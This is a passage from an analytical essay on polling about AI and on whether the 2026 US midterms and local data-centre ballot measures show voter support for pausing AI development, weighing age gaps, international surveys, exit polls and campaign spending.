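In June, the AI Policy Institute found that 73 percent of voters aged 65 and older were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those aged 18 to 34. Two other polls found younger people more negative. In the September AP-NORC poll, 70 percent of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60 percent of those 60 and older. In the October poll for ABC, 65 percent of those under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of people aged 40 and over.

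The method could explain part of this. If careless young panel members clicked answers at random in the June survey, they would have made their age group look less concerned than it is. The institute also surveyed likely voters, who may differ from other people their age. Young adults may also have become more worried between June and September, but a reversal this large in three months seems unlikely.

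Two Fox polls make the wording look more important. In December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to support careful development over racing countries like China. Six weeks later, in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), the older voters were more likely to say AI use was moving too fast. Fox used the same polling firms and mix of telephone and online interviews both times.

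Young people use AI more, and in Fox's January poll more of them said it had helped them than harmed them. So they may be comfortable with people using today's AI but uneasy about what companies will build next. Older people may mostly object to AI appearing in everything they use. This explanation would fit both Fox results and the AP-NORC poll, which was about AI's development rather than its use. It fits the ABC result less well, because people can judge AI's effect on society by its use or its development. The polls so far don't support the claim that concern about AI simply rises or falls with age.

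### Britain, China and other countries

Politico also asked people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain about a pause. Support ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain, and between 30 and 40 percent in each country wanted development to continue. Digi24's figures show a majority for a pause only in Britain, although its report opens by claiming that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want one.

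Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American group that supports new technology, told Politico that most people have heard frightening stories about AI but haven't felt its benefits. In every country polled except Spain, at least a third of people had seldom or never used AI. Chilson expects fear to fade as people gain experience with it. But American voters have slowly grown more concerned since 2023, even though people have been using AI more.

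For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked about everyday AI in 25 countries in early 2025, interviewing more than 28,000 adults outside the United States. Interviewers telephoned people in richer countries such as Britain and Japan and visited them at home in places such as India and Kenya. Concern was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia and Brazil, according to Futurism. No more than 30 percent of people in any country were mainly excited. In a YouGov survey of nine Western countries, the English-speaking countries were consistently more negative about AI than the Western European ones. Language cannot fully explain the difference, because Italians were among the most worried in Pew's survey.

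None of these surveys included mainland China. A June 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam, did not cover China either (GZERO Media, 2026). The available evidence on Chinese opinion mostly concerns consumer products. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of respondents in China thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos interviews people online in China, so its respondents there tend to be more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. People can also like AI products and still fear superintelligence. The Ipsos survey is a reason not to assume that Chinese citizens want a pause, but it does not show that they oppose one.

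Safety testing has broader support. The *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023), by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, found widespread approval of it in nine countries, including Japan. But most of the research comes from rich democracies. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of such surveys, warns against applying their findings elsewhere because attitudes can vary greatly between cultures.

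### Which opinions survive a change of wording

Majorities support binding rules across different question wordings. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about federal oversight in eight ways in June, and between 59 and 78 percent favoured it each time. The lowest figure was for government safety tests, after voters had read critics' warnings that testing might slow American AI and give the government too much influence. When Quinnipiac asked adults whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if development slowed, 86 percent said yes and 9 percent said no.

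Most voters want these rules to be compulsory. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, they preferred required reviews of advanced models to voluntary ones by 65 to 22 percent, and government standards to company standards by 62 to 24. Support for government oversight was almost the same in Fox's December poll, where 61 percent of voters chose some part of government to oversee AI. That total was split between state governments at 26 percent, Congress at 24 and the president at 11, so the technology industry, at 28 percent, was chosen more often than any other single body. Americans have not settled on who should write the rules, and in January 63 percent of voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

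Most people also want AI to slow down. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77 percent chose either slowing or stopping. Like AP-NORC, Fox and YouGov found majorities in 2026 who thought AI was moving too fast. Fox asked about the use of AI in January and found 6 in 10, and YouGov asked about its development in May and found 71 percent, TechRadar reports.

Majority support for an outright stop is much less secure. In the American polls of 2026, most people supported a stop when the only alternative was no regulation, or when a pollster asked about the Sanders–Casar plan by itself, but not when they could choose to slow down or to impose safety standards. Few Americans seem to reject AI on principle. In the Wisconsin survey, Eom and colleagues found that 49.5 percent disagreed with the view that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits. Sanders and Casar can fairly say that most voters would ban more powerful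 AI for now rather than leave it unregulated, but not that most prefer a ban to other kinds of regulation.

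## Whether opinion on AI decides votes

People can tell a pollster they want a ban without giving anything up, but in an election they must choose between candidates who disagree about much else. In the midterms of 3 November 2026, Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to 80,000 Hours. Many of them had campaigned against AI data centres, and dozens of towns voted the same day on whether to limit such centres. David Krueger, one of the researchers behind the hardwired pause, concludes that voters "want a pause on AI development itself". A narrower reading is that they objected to higher electricity bills, noise and water use, and would have objected to a steelworks for similar reasons.

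### The votes on data centres

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, lists 41 local measures on data centres. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that favoured them, so the industry lost 40 of the 41.

| What was on the ballot | Number | Where | Result |
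|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 | All passed |
| Partial ban, often on large sites only | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 | All passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | All passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio 4, Wisconsin 1 | All passed |
| Non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Illinois | Both passed |
| Extra review of large projects | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |
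| Non-binding statement in favour | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 | All defeated |
| Rezoning or other approval for particular sites | 6 | Ohio 5, Nevada 1 | All defeated |

Other reports gave quite different totals. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported that 33 restrictive measures passed out of 45. That figure comes from an early-Wednesday count by the polling firm Redbud Consulting, whose *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains the method. The firm called a measure won only once the count was complete. Six more measures were heading the same way, five places had posted no results, and the industry had won one. The firm also counted the defeat of a pro-industry measure as a win for restriction, so some of the 33 were proposals that voters had rejected.

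Maine probably accounts for the remaining difference. Ballotpedia lists four measures there, while Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) names eight towns. Adding four to Ballotpedia's count gives 44 of 45, which matches the 44 wins later reported in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), which cites the polling firm. Six towns had also voted on data centres earlier in the year, bringing Ballotpedia's total to 46 of 47 (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026). Four more votes were due in December.

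The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, where voters rejected stricter reviews of large projects by 325 to 105. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) notes that the measure would not have affected the data centre a company was already building there. But according to The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*, a councilman feared that the company would try to remove its site from the town, which would then lose the tax revenue. The man who led the campaign for the measure said that, given the wording on the ballot, "even I would've voted no".

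The margins elsewhere averaged 49 percentage points, and both Republican Edgewater in Florida and Democratic Alhambra in California voted for bans, writes the political scientist Trish in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (2026). But these towns are not a representative sample of the country. Citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so most of the votes took place where people had already organised against a project. The local measures drew 265,967 votes in total (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*), while the previous two midterms each drew more than 100 million voters.

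#### What the measures restrict

The measures concern land, electricity and water, and none limits what AI a company may train. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development, AI-related or not, that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons a day.

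Many of the partial bans apply only above 25 megawatts, so a town could fully enforce its new cap and still host a training run that the Sanders–Casar bill would stop. If a chip comparable to Nvidia's H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a 25-megawatt site can run nearly 17,000 of them. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, they would reach the bill's limit of 10^25 operations in about 17 days.

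The measures probably won't slow AI much for now. Ohio projects that already have permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans across the country had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts should come online by 2027. If many more towns and whole states adopt limits, companies will find it harder to build elsewhere.

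### Why people oppose data centres

Opposition to data centres extends well beyond the places that voted. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, found that 49 percent opposed new data centres in their area, 21 percent supported them and 30 percent were neutral. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 72 percent of voters opposed one in their community. Opposition may have grown over the summer, but the Annenberg survey offered a neutral answer, which usually reduces the share of people who say they are opposed.

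The best evidence on motives comes from an August survey of 1,000 adults that let people explain their views. It found 65 percent opposed to data centres in their communities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). People cited damage to the environment in 28 percent of the answers, quality of life in 15 percent, distrust of AI and its industry in 13 percent and utility costs in 10 percent.

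Distrust of AI therefore motivated only a minority of respondents. Even the respondent quoted as an example wanted AI "better regulated" and "proven safe" before massive deployment, which is closer to a demand for safety standards than for a permanent stop. Open-ended questions tend to miss secondary reasons, though. Someone who writes about a river may also be afraid of AI, and water is an easier complaint to bring to a zoning board.

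Utility bills seem to have mattered more during the campaign than the August answers suggest. An organiser in northern Florida told Mother Jones that people at the door nearly always brought up utility bills and data centres. In Ohio, WVXU found some people who were already making difficult choices about money and feared higher electricity bills. Others worried about noise, water and officials who kept projects secret.

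Concern about jobs could lead people to support or oppose data centres. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce argues that towns with restrictions will lose investment and employment. In the Annenberg survey, 41 percent of workers were worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. A person with that worry might oppose a data centre even if it brought jobs to the town, but the survey did not test this.

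People's views of data centres also follow their views of AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. This fits Krueger's reading, but the result would be the same if people were only weighing benefits against drawbacks, since someone who finds AI useless has no reason to put up with a data centre's noise.

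An AI Policy Institute result is more informative because the institute changed the alternative to a ban. Support for a local ban on data centres fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative included rules on AI. About a third of the ban's supporters, it seems, would let companies build data centres if the government regulated AI. They objected at least partly to AI, but they wanted rules more than a halt. The result would be stronger if the institute had also offered lower electricity bills as an alternative, because people may accept a data centre in exchange for something they want.

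### How much AI mattered to voters

In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, a smaller share than for some other issues. In the exit poll by CBS News (2026), about nine in ten said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living. The NBC question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter worried only about a data centre being built nearby could have said yes.

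AI ranked lower in surveys that compared issues directly. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44 percent of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote, against 84 percent for the economy. AI came 11th of 16 issues, just behind gun policy. Among those backing Democrats, 54 percent called AI very important, compared with 34 percent of those backing Republicans. In an October AP-NORC poll, reported in Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, about four in ten voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, half as many as said the same of lowering living costs.

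Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash against Republicans. This could be true even though AI ranked 11th in importance, because most people who vote on guns or abortion chose their party long ago, while a new issue can still change how people vote. In Pew's survey, 61 percent of voters disliked leaders who supported data centres nearby and only 8 percent liked them. Among Republican voters, 44 percent disliked them and 14 percent liked them. A candidate had little to gain by defending data centres, even if few people voted mainly on the issue.

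### Candidates who ran against data centres

The clearest test was in Ohio, which Donald Trump had carried three times. Democrat Sherrod Brown called Republican Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50 to 45.1 percent. But Husted attached conditions to his defence of data centres. He introduced a bill to protect other customers from the electricity costs of large users, according to *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* (Clark, 2026). In the race for governor, Democrat Amy Acton wanted a conditional pause on data centres, while Republican Vivek Ramaswamy opposed property tax breaks for them and wanted them to supply their own energy. Acton won, but both candidates offered something to voters who disliked data centres.

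In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium on new data centres and unseated Governor Greg Abbott. Krueger cites her victory as part of the revolt, but Democrats won every office in the state, so she might well have won without the promise. He also cites New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, who adopted a call for a moratorium and was re-elected. Her win is more interesting because it came in a terrible year for her party, but she also had the advantages of an incumbent.

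Slade and colleagues found at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had supported a federal moratorium on data centres, including 17 who took seats from Republicans. They do not say how many candidates with the same position lost, or how Democrats who avoided it did in similar districts. Without those figures, the count mostly shows that many Democrats held a popular position in a year when Democrats won.

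The August survey was a more careful attempt to separate the issue from party. People who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But they did not control for opinions of Trump or the economy, and some voters may have adopted the position of a candidate they already liked.

The Democrats' victory had many other causes. Trump's approval stood at 38 percent in early exit polls. Most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran was wrong, according to CBS News (2026). About four in ten voters said they meant their vote for Congress to express opposition to him, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). AI may have changed the result in a close race, but nobody has shown that it did in any particular race.

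The issue more plausibly decided some local contests, where Trump and the war in Iran mattered much less. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, removed their mayor and two council members in recall elections that grew out of the dispute over data centres.

### What the money bought

Citing figures from the tracking firm AdImpact, Clark reports that campaigns spent about $173 million on advertising about data centres, almost all of it negative. This total includes ads by ordinary candidates attacking each other, so it does not measure what the AI industry spent.

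Elon Musk spent $474 million on the midterms, according to Mother Jones, more than any individual had ever given in one election cycle. He supported Republicans and conservative groups as well as candidates favourable to AI. About $224 million went to Texas, where Slade and colleagues say both of his preferred candidates lost. Musk has many political interests, so neither his spending nor its failure can be attributed to AI alone.

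Two groups with narrower aims had large budgets before the campaign began. Leading the Future, which opposes state regulation of AI and is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. To judge which side got more for its money, one would have to compare the candidates each group backed with similar candidates it did not back, since political groups often support people who are likely to win anyway.

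The industry lost the local votes almost everywhere, although the campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that companies and their allies outspent residents by about 100 to 1. The true ratio may have been far lower. The spending could still have reduced the industry's margins of defeat, since it may have spent most heavily where it was already likely to lose.

### A pause on AI, or a quieter neighbour?

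Krueger, who also runs a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, supports his reading with polls as well as the November results. One poll found that 70 percent of Democrats would support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. The polls are relevant, but the votes add little to them, because Hinojosa and Ayotte promised to stop construction and none of the local measures was about a pause on AI. Krueger himself says that a moratorium on new data centres would not be enough to stop AI development.

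The local-cost reading has a weakness too, because many people oppose data centres that would be built far from them. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Most of them don't live near a proposed site. They may worry about AI, but a distant data centre can also raise their electricity bills.

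A pollster could separate these motives by asking people about two data centres of the same size. The first would be silent, pay for its own power and use little water, but train the next generation of frontier models. The second would be noisy and raise local bills, but only store hospital records. If Krueger is right, many people should still oppose the first, but if the dispute is about local effects, most of the opposition should be to the second.

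A statewide vote would be a less exact test. Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment to prohibit large data centres. Most voters would not live near a site, so noise would matter less than it did in November, but concern about electricity bills could still affect the result. Only a ballot question about training AI models would ask voters directly whether they want the pause that Krueger says they want.
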